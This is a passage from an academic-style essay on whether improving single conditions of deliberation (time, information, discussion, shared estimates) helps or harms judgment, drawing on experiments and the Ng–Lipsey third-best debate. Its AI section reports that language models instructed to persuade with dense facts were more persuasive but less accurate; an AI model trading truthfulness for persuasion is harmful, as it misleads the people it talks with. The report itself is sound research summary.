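Numerate people differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups cannot show the effect of more thinking. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) instead limited thinking for a randomly assigned group. Their American subjects read arguments for and against human-caused climate change and said how much they agreed. Some had unlimited time, while the others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while reading.

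In two studies, Bago and colleagues found that having time to think did not make people follow their party more closely after accounting for their prior beliefs about climate change, but its effect did depend on those beliefs. People who accepted climate change agreed about 8 points less with arguments *against* it, which run counter to the scientific consensus, when they had time to think. People who rejected climate change agreed with those arguments 13 points more in the first study and 10 points more in the second. Time made no significant difference to either group's view of the arguments *for* climate change.

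This is the clearest case of a backfire in these experiments, but only about 15 per cent of the sample rejected climate change. On the first study's figures, time to think therefore lowered agreement with the misleading arguments by about 5 points on average across the whole sample. A council that knew nothing about its citizens' beliefs would do better to give them time, although on this evidence it would do better to hurry them if it were dealing only with those who reject climate change.

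Bago and colleagues point out that when thinking strengthens a false belief, bias need not be involved. Someone who meets a claim that conflicts with everything she knows about a subject has good reason to doubt the source. Suppose two people each think a website is as likely to be reliable as not, and that a reliable website is right 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one half the time. The website reports that people are warming the planet. A reader who was already 90 per cent sure of this should raise her confidence in the website from 50 to 62 per cent. A reader who was 90 per cent sure that the warming is natural should lower hers to 26 per cent. Both are following Bayes' rule. The second reader should also become somewhat less sure that the warming is natural, but she will still be fairly sure of it and will give less weight to the website's next report.

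The rival explanation is that people look for excuses to keep beliefs they are attached to. Bago and colleagues admit that the same results fit this explanation, but they prefer the Bayesian one because it explains political and non-political reasoning in the same way. They also found that time to think strengthened the influence of earlier beliefs most when the arguments were unfamiliar. If people were defending cherished beliefs, one might expect the reverse, since they have usually had more practice countering familiar arguments. *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, a 2025 paper, still treats both explanations as possible.

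On both readings, time to think does not help the doubters by itself. On the Bayesian reading, they also need accurate information from a source they trust before they start thinking. On the other reading, they would need to lose their stake in the answer.

### Single improvements that helped or did nothing

Improving a single condition has sometimes improved judgment. In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) trained people in approximate arithmetic, and the participants' judgments of risk became more consistent. This result is compatible with the two studies of polarization because consistent judgments need not be accurate. Someone may rank a set of risks consistently and still overrate all of them.

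In *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by “Survey Methods 101”*, the researchers taught some people how to tell a good opinion poll from a bad one. Among the better educated, those who had taken the lesson gave much less credit to poor polls, whether or not the results suited them. The less educated gained less. Here too the benefit of a single improvement depended on something else, this time on education rather than partisan feeling.

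Paying people to reason well seems to help less. Four studies in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) tested people on syllogisms, short arguments whose conclusions may or may not follow from their premises. Ideology impaired their performance when the arguments had political content, and a bonus for correct answers did not reduce the effect. So a lack of motivation probably did not cause the impairment.

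Knowing one's own limits may matter more. According to *Contested science*, people with better insight into how well they had interpreted the evidence were less likely to move to a more extreme view after reading it. Only about 12 per cent of people did so on climate change and 9 per cent on nanotechnology. The finding is a correlation, but it fits the clinic model, in which the committee could have avoided all the harm by knowing how it read the file.

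### Discussion with and without balance

Group discussion gives people more arguments and more time, and whether this helps seems to depend on who is in the group. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe a small experiment they ran in Colorado. They recruited 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, and formed ten groups, each drawn from a single city. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and members recorded their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

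The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike. A likely reason is that people who agree mostly know arguments for the same side, so each member hears several new reasons for what she already thought and few against it. If there is a right answer about, say, a climate treaty, discussion moved one city towards it and the other away from it, much as time to think did with believers and doubters. But ten groups is a very small sample, and none of them mixed people from the two cities.

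In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä report an experiment in Finland. They sorted about 200 people by their views on immigration and placed some in like-minded groups and others in mixed ones. Every group had a moderator and rules for respectful discussion. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people who opposed immigration became more tolerant after discussing it with one another.

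The rules might explain the difference from Colorado, but all the groups had them, so the experiment couldn't isolate their effect. A later Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) had like-minded groups discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland, some freely and some with a moderator and rules. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the moderated ones. Better procedure therefore made up, at least partly, for the lack of opposing views, contrary to the worry that improving one condition is useless while another fails.

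James Fishkin's deliberative polls improve several conditions at once. A random sample of citizens reads briefing papers that advocates of different positions have checked for balance, discusses them in small moderated groups, and questions experts who disagree with one another. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. Compared with a control group, the participants moved closer together on policy and came to dislike the other party less.

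This suggests that improving many conditions together can do what improving one alone cannot, but it does not show which of them mattered. An earlier poll in New Haven, Connecticut, came closer to showing that. Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants discuss a regional airport first and the other half start with the sharing of tax revenue between towns, to separate the effect of discussion from that of everything else. Discussion changed opinions considerably on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, but only slightly on the airport, which people had argued about for years.

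Participants in a deliberative poll can move closer together without moving closer to the truth. If one party was right about health care at the start, the weekend may have made its members less right. Deliberative polls also ask about policies for which nobody knows the correct answer.

### Sharing estimates

On questions with known answers, a crowd's average guess is often better than most individual guesses, because people's errors partly cancel. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich for facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Some students saw the others' guesses or the average guess, and some saw neither. Students who saw this information gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but their average did not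 get much better.

Suppose that three people guess 100, 400 and 700 when the truth is 600. After hearing one another, they guess 350, 400 and 450. The average is 400 both times. The first guesses spanned the truth, but the second all fall short of it, so a council that used the spread of opinion to judge its uncertainty would be misled. But the average individual error fell from 267 to 200. Simon Farrell made this point about the original data the same year, arguing that social influence had helped the individuals but not the crowd. Whether sharing did harm therefore depends on whether somebody will use the separate guesses or the average.

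Later experiments were more favourable to sharing. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) placed people in networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours. The average guess improved, because people who were far off tended to revise more than people who were nearly right. When one person at the centre had much more influence than the rest, the group moved towards that person's guess, whether or not it was accurate. Becker, Centola and Ethan Porter (2019) then put Democrats and Republicans in separate networks and asked them factual questions on which the parties differ. Even these like-minded groups became more accurate, and the two parties' answers ended up closer together.

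Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) had 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answer general-knowledge questions alone and then in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Shared information was useful in these experiments because participants had equal influence and a chance to give reasons. They did not have to gather the evidence themselves, so the danger in Zollman's simulations could not arise.

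### AI models with more information or more time

With an AI system, a researcher can change one condition and keep the rest of the thinker the same. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and checked about 467,000 of the models' factual claims. Models told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence were about 27 per cent more persuasive than models given a basic instruction to persuade, but they were also less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others.

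The denser arguments gave listeners more information only in the sense that they contained more claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less truthful. Good's theorem assumes that a person knows how far to trust her evidence, but people in these conversations had no easy way to tell that the denser arguments were less reliable. However, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they ended up further from the truth, since many of the issues had no agreed answer.

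Giving a model more time to reason can also make its answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer. In one, a question told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability that the apple was of a certain variety, and asked how many fruits there were. With longer reasoning, some models were more often distracted by the probability. In another, models had to predict students' grades from facts about how they lived. They began with the sensible assumption that hours of study matter most, but with more reasoning they shifted to features that predicted grades less well. Adding worked examples largely corrected this error.

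The second result resembles Bago's finding. Given more time, the models moved away from a good first guess when they had nothing to check it against, but a little evidence made the extra time useful. However, the researchers built these tasks to find failures. Longer reasoning helps a great deal on most difficult problems in mathematics and programming. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested and might not make these mistakes.

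### How often improvement did harm

The table lists what happened when researchers raised one condition, or compared people who differed in it.

| Condition | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy, on political tables | Partisan motives | Kahan and colleagues: helped only with welcome answers; Stagnaro and colleagues: helped equally with both |
| Time to think | Beliefs about the climate | Bago and colleagues: believers more accurate, doubters less |
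| Payment for accuracy | Ideology | No change |
| Lesson on polls | Education | Helped, mostly the better educated |
| Free discussion | One-sided membership | Colorado and Finland: more extreme opinions |
| Discussion with rules | One-sided membership | Finland: no polarization |
| Sharing guesses | Individual knowledge | Lorenz: crowd no better; Becker: crowd better if influence was equal |
| Longer reasoning by a model | Its distractions | Worse on chosen tasks |

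None of the human experiments clearly made a whole sample less accurate. The harm was limited to part of the sample, usually people who started from a mistake, such as the doubters in Bago's studies. It was more likely when nobody in the group could present the other side, or when one person had much more influence than the rest. Most failures occurred because a particular complementary condition was missing, and in several cases a modest amount of that condition was enough to prevent them: a moderator, equal influence or a few worked examples.

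This count doesn't measure how often partial improvement does harm in general, because researchers look for surprising results and journals tend to publish them, as the history of the numeracy experiment shows. Americans' answers to questions about American controversies are also a narrow basis for claims about reflection everywhere.

Extrapolating from hours to years is even harder. Randomized experiments can show cause but last a weekend at most, while the surveys measure education, which builds up over years, but cannot show cause. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed their Texas participants again about a year later and found that they had voted differently from the control group. This suggests that a weekend can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show what a decade of such weekends would do.

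Longer periods of reflection could make the results better or worse. People with years to think choose their own sources and friends instead of reading what an experimenter gives them, so a small initial leaning can determine most of what they later learn. The doubters who distrusted one website would go and find another. But over years people also face bad consequences they cannot explain away and have children who do not share their views, neither of which Bago's subjects encountered while reading six arguments.

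The experiments also measure success mostly by accuracy, which is possible because a table about handguns has a right answer whichever way its headings are arranged. But the voters in Texas changed their opinions about immigration, and no control group could show whether they would have held the new opinions after unlimited reflection.

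## Choosing what to improve when the ideal is out of reach

The council still has to set next year's budget for the clinic committee. It could pay for more evidence, training or longer meetings, and the theorem of the second best does not settle which to choose. People who accept that partial improvement can do harm have given several answers.

### Third best

Ng's answer is that officials who know very little should often follow the ideal rules anyway. Ng (2017), in *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best*, an article that first appeared in 1977, considers officials who know that something has gone wrong elsewhere in the economy but have no idea how it affects the decision in front of them. Ng calls this Informational Poverty. Applied to a tax on one good, the argument runs as follows:

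1. In an ideal economy, the best tax on the good is zero.
2. A fault elsewhere that nobody can remove, such as a tax on another good, moves the best tax away from zero.
3. The officials have no more reason to think that the best tax is now above zero than below it.
4. The further a tax is from its best value, the more damage each further step away does. (Economists call a curve with this shape concave.)
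5. So a departure from zero would lose more if it went the wrong way than it would gain if it went the right way, and the officials should keep the tax at zero.

Suppose the best tax is either 3 or −3 per cent, with equal chances, and the loss is the square of the difference between the actual tax and the best one. A tax of zero gives a loss of 9 in either case. A tax of 1 gives a loss of 4 or 16, which averages 10, and a tax of 3 gives a loss of 0 or 36, which averages 18.

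In Ng's example the economy was ideal until something disturbed it, so the tax was already zero. Real officials inherit a tax of, say, 5 per cent in an economy that was never ideal. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, argues that if they do not know whether the best tax is higher or lower, the same reasoning favours keeping the existing tax.

Lipsey and Ng disagree about whether uncertainty over the best tax should be centred on zero or on the current tax. If the best tax is equally likely to be 3 or −3, moving from 5 to 0 cuts the average loss from 34 to 9. If it is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the same move raises the average loss from 9 to 34. Lipsey and Ng (2017), in *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, accept that both theories are formally correct. But Lipsey thinks that Ng's rule applies only where officials already follow the ideal rule, while Ng thinks it applies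 whether they do or not. Ng complains that economics would be useless if every status quo deserved protection. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, answers that he would protect a status quo only where officials know nothing about it, and that officials should spend their effort where they have some idea which way to move.

Who is right probably depends on how the present arrangement came about. If a lobby obtained the 5 per cent tax thirty years ago, the figure is little evidence of where the best tax lies. If people have adjusted a practice for generations because it kept going wrong, its present form is some evidence of what works, and our uncertainty about the best form should centre on it. Ordinary deliberation seems to have been shaped in both ways.

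Lipsey also doubts the fourth step. A high enough tax on peanuts would make people stop buying them, and raising it further would change nothing. If damage instead kept growing faster and faster, a high enough tax on peanuts alone could reduce a whole community's welfare to zero. So the curve flattens far from the best value, and a random change there can be a good bet because there is little left to lose. A random change may also be a good bet for a committee that already gets nearly everything wrong.

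Ng's argument requires a rule that can be broken in two directions, so it suits some rules of good reflection, such as equal speaking time, better than others. Suppose the chair of a meeting suspects that something outside the hall has tilted the debate, but cannot tell which side it favours. Ten extra minutes for the harbour's supporters are as likely to make the tilt worse as to remove it, so she should keep to equal time. Similarly, people who suspect some unknown distortion should still weigh a report without regard to who wrote it.

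Complete information and unlimited time are different, because by the standard of the ideal nobody can have too much of either. The committee falls far short of the ideal on both, so following the ideal means making a change and cannot be defended by citing the danger of leaving a safe position. The council may also know which way the danger lies, since it knows which district the members look down on. Ng calls this situation, in which officials can see which way to adjust but not exactly how far, Informational Scarcity, and he too recommends departing from the ideal rule there. In *Theory of Third Best*, Ng (2017) argues that general rules and local knowledge need not be alternatives, since officials need local knowledge to tell which situation they are in.

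Lipsey and Ng disagree less once the size of the fault is taken into account. In one of Lipsey's examples, people divide their spending equally among three goods, and one good carries a 10 per cent tax that nobody can remove. The best tax on another good is then 4.8 per cent, and abolishing any tax on it below 9.8 per cent lowers welfare. Nearly the same rule applied to the council's two biases about the flooded region, where removing one helped only if it was more than twice the size of the other. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, uses similar figures to argue that the advice to adopt ideal rules is potentially "seriously harmful". But in this example, abolishing a tax of 4.8 per cent lowers welfare by only about a fortieth of one per cent, and abolishing a tax of 50 per cent would clearly help. Ng's *Effective Altruism Despite the Second-best Challenge* (2020) likewise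 advises governments and donors to concentrate on the areas furthest from where they should be. For reflection, this means that the council should worry less about interactions when it corrects a gross fault, such as members who never open the file, than when it refines a process that already works fairly well.

### Improving conditions in groups

If a few conditions interact with one another but not with the rest, the council can improve those few together and the others whenever it has the money. More pages and more evenings belong together, because members who get only the pages will skim them. The value of an interpreter for residents who speak another language probably depends on neither, so the council could hire one right away. This approach takes much less knowledge than a search for the best attainable arrangement, because the council only has to know which conditions change the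 value of others, not how much each one is worth.

The interaction between two improvements is the gain from making both minus the gains from making each alone. It is zero if the conditions are separable. For the paint factory, both reforms together add 50, while competition alone adds −400 and the pollution tax alone adds −262.5, so the interaction is 712.5. For the committee that skips one side of a file of ten documents, both improvements together add 0.082, while information alone adds −0.763 and fairness alone adds 0, so the interaction is 0.845.

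To measure an interaction, the council would need many committees working under four arrangements (neither improvement, each alone, and both). Estimating an interaction takes about four times as many committees as estimating an average effect of the same size with equal precision. This may be one reason why the experiments on numeracy and partisan bias disagreed for so long. Six conditions also make 15 pairs, and three or more conditions may also interact.

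A group may also contain a condition the council cannot change. If information and freedom from bias belong to the same group and the bias cannot be reduced, the council cannot improve the two together, and the method's only guidance on information is to wait. Larger groups will make this more common. In the extreme case, every condition belongs to one group, and the council must again improve all of them together or none.

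### What has to come first

When the council cannot improve two conditions at once, it can start with the one that makes the other safe, as it did in the clinic model by training the members before sending them the file. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a well-known argument of this kind about humanity in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and developed it in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They considered drugs, implants and genetic changes that would make people cleverer and so speed up science. As science advances, it takes fewer people and less money to make a weapon that could kill millions, and one person with terrible motives may be enough.

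Suppose that one person in ten million would release a deadly disease if they knew how. If 10,000 people know how, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 0.1 per cent. If ten million people know how, the chance is about 63 per cent. To keep the risk at its earlier level, the share of willing people would have to fall a thousandfold. Persson and Savulescu conclude that there is a reason not to speed up the growth of knowledge unless moral character also improves greatly. They grant that there are also reasons to speed it up, and do not claim to settle which reasons are stronger.

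John Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, replies that learning and reasoning are among the main ways people become better. Much racism, for example, rests on false beliefs that education can correct. If Harris is right, character is not separate from learning and reasoning, so no one could improve it first. The experiments on partisans support him only weakly, since numerate people were no fairer than others.

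Elizabeth Fenton's *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010) raises a different difficulty. Nobody yet knows how to improve people's character by biomedical means, and finding out would take the sort of scientific progress that Persson and Savulescu regard as dangerous. The clinic committee could face the same problem, because the members may notice their prejudice only when they see a record of the harbour's past defeats, which is itself information. It would then be sensible to show the members this evidence about themselves, train them, and only afterwards send the evidence about the two districts. This option is easy to miss if we treat "information" as a single condition.

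Some development economists similarly advise governments to first remove the obstacle that most holds back the economy. They choose it mainly for the size of the benefit rather than for safety, because a reform with a large direct benefit is more likely to outweigh unforeseen side effects. This ordering can conflict with one based on safety. For example, a lack of evidence might be what limits the committee most, even though the committee's fairness is what makes evidence safe.

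Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, worries that AI will improve humanity's abilities in the wrong order. Developers can train AI systems on their successes and failures in engineering and much of mathematics, because there are ways to check the results. Philosophy has no agreed test of success, and nobody can say exactly what philosophers do when they reason well. AI might therefore speed up engineering much more than philosophical judgement, leaving people to make huge and lasting choices about what to value with no more wisdom than they have now. Dai has urged researchers to study how good philosophical reasoning works so that AI systems can help with that too.

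The argument is strong if judgement lags behind, but improving the conditions in order requires someone who can delay some of them. The council can do this because it controls both the training budget and the postal service that delivers the file. No one has that control over science or AI, and a developer who waits for philosophy to catch up may only lose ground to one who does not. In that case, the useful part of the advice is to put extra effort into the lagging condition, without counting on anyone to delay the others.

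### Steps that each stage approves

If nobody can work out the right order in advance, people could improve a little and then decide what to improve next. Christiano suggested this in the discussion under Carlsmith's essay on idealized values. He thinks people could often trust slightly improved versions of themselves, such as ones who no longer have to fend off catastrophe, to make better decisions about how to improve further. He proposes small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, because he does not want to accept just any process whose product approves of it.

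This rules out the hypnotist, because under Christiano's rule the person he would turn into a paperclip maximizer would have to approve the hypnosis beforehand, and she would refuse. The early steps can also be ordinary. A tired, cold and distracted person working on a hard problem can see without a theory of ideal reflection that it would help to sleep, turn up the heating and close the door.

Christiano himself says that the method quickly loses its value once people have repaired the most obvious faults. He also doubts that even simple repairs are neutral. A repair may change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, and in a group the early steps can shift the balance of power.

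Someone can also approve every step of a change but reject the change as a whole. Suppose a woman accepts any change that makes her care at most one per cent less about her friends. After 69 such changes she cares half as much about them as she did, which she would have refused at the start. She could guard against this by letting her original self veto any stage, but then she could never change more than that self can appreciate. Bias is another problem, because members who wrongly think they read evidence fairly will approve a longer file both before and after reading it.

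Approval might be worth more if it came from people with different ideals. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, argues that theorists who give up the claim to a complete ideal can make progress over time through incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One resident may want the clinic decision to be correct, another a fair hearing, and a third only to avoid a lawsuit, yet all three can support publishing the committee's reasons. Requiring such agreement protects against steps that suit only one party's values, but less against steps that backfire. Before the trouble started, all three would probably also have supported sending the committee more evidence.

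Small steps have a further problem, even if everyone judges each of them correctly. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, where similar societies are near each other and better ones are higher. If the features of a society do not interact, the landscape is smooth, and someone who always walks uphill will reach the top. Gaus points out that she then does not need an ideal to guide her. If the features interact, the landscape is rugged, with many peaks, and walking uphill may take her to a low one.

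The town with the paint factory is on such a landscape. If it starts with an untaxed monopoly, any single reform makes things worse, although the highest point is only two reforms away. If it has already brought in competitors, it can improve in two ways. Taxing the pollution takes it to the highest point, while restoring the monopoly takes it to a lower peak, further from the ideal, where no single reform is an improvement.

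Gaus thinks that people sometimes have to choose between a nearby improvement and a move towards the ideal that makes things worse for now. The choice is hard because they know a lot about societies like their own and very little about distant ones, so the nearby gain is fairly certain and the distant one is a guess. On an extremely rugged landscape, where similar societies can differ greatly in value, knowing where the ideal lies would not help, since it would not indicate how good the societies around it are. If the value of each combination of six conditions were random, for instance, there would be about nine local peaks on average. An ideal is most useful when the landscape is neither smooth nor extremely rugged.

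Gaus proposes that many communities with different outlooks explore different parts of the landscape and learn from one another. That may be good advice for a large population, but a single committee or person cannot explore many parts at once, and has to decide how much worse it is willing to let things get on the way to something better.

### Trying a change and taking it back

Another option is to try a change, whether or not it resembles the ideal, and compare the results with those of ordinary deliberation. The council can do this without a theory of how the conditions interact. If the town with the paint factory brings in competitors for a year, it will notice that the river is worse and can reconsider. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the option open has a value that a simple comparison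 of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Reversible changes are therefore better candidates for trials.

Some changes also remove the wish to undo them. The father whose year of seminars left him indifferent to his children will not ask for his old attachment back. So the power to reverse a change should lie with people who have not been through it, such as a group that kept deliberating in the old way.

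Several tests can reveal faults in a committee's decisions even when nobody knows the right answer. They partly meet the main objection, that nobody can judge results without that answer, though this remains a serious problem for questions of value. The council can give a committee the same file twice, with the districts' names exchanged the second time, and see whether the verdict changes with the evidence or with the name. Kahan and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the headings on their tables. The council can also give one file to two committees that work separately. If they choose opposite sites in 40 per cent of cases, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates must average at least 20 per cent.

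These tests can reveal errors but can't rule them out. Two committees that agree may share a prejudice, and a verdict that stays the same when the names are exchanged may still be wrong. If both procedures pass a test, the council can't use it to choose between them.

Lipsey suggests that economists who cannot compute what is best for a whole community ask narrower questions, such as where to build a bridge to reduce traffic congestion. The council could ask which procedure chooses sites that more patients reach within half an hour. It can check that, and undo a procedure that does badly. But a narrower question leaves out more of what the town cares about, and a committee that knows how the council will judge it may start to neglect whatever the question leaves out.

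### Ten years of bias

Suppose the committee decides one case like the clinic every year, with the same stakes as in the clinic model. It has five documents for each case and could have ten from this year on, but nobody can reduce its bias for ten years, perhaps because of the members' terms of office.

In that model, doubling the evidence gains 0.064 per decision if the members are fair, loses 0.010 if they give the harbour's documents half their due weight, and loses 0.757 if they ignore those documents. Over ten years, doubling would gain about 0.64 in the best case and lose about 7.6 in the worst. If the council considers only these two cases, it should wait unless it thinks the chance of the worst case is below about 8 per cent.

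Ng's rule does not apply, since the council knows which district the members dislike. Lipsey's preference for the status quo is close to right, but members who ignore one side would do better with four documents than with five, because they would reject the harbour only if all four counted against it. Each decision would be worth 0.014 instead of −0.006. The best attainable arrangement has less evidence than the present one, which is an instance of the departure claim.

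Anyone who improves interacting conditions together, or puts fairness first, will wait ten years and then provide both. Waiting does little harm if the bias is severe, but a fair committee would lose 0.064 on every decision for a decade because the council wrongly suspected it of bias. Asking the members for approval would have the opposite result, since they would vote for the longer file.

Adding one document at a time would limit the damage if someone could measure the value of the members' decisions. Going from five documents to six lowers that value from −0.006 to −0.086 for members who ignore one side, so an observer who saw the drop would stop there. Nobody can see it directly, because the town learns slowly, if ever, whether a rejected site was suitable.

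A trial without consequences would probably tell the council more. Members could judge old files of ten documents while still deciding real cases on five. If the model's assumptions hold, fair members would reject the harbour in about 22 per cent of these files, and members who ignore its documents would reject it in about 78 per cent. In ten files, the council would expect roughly two rejections from fair members and eight from members who ignore the documents, and it would not need to know which sites were really suitable. It could also swap the districts' names in half of the files, in case the harbour is a bad site more often than the model assumes. If the trial went well, the council could double the evidence in real cases this year.

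If it went badly, the council could collect the additional documents and keep them sealed until the bias is gone, although illness rates from ten years ago will be of little use by then. It could also give them to a committee from a neighbouring town. That committee has no contempt for the harbour and could read all ten documents now, but its members may not know the streets, and no one at the harbour elected them.
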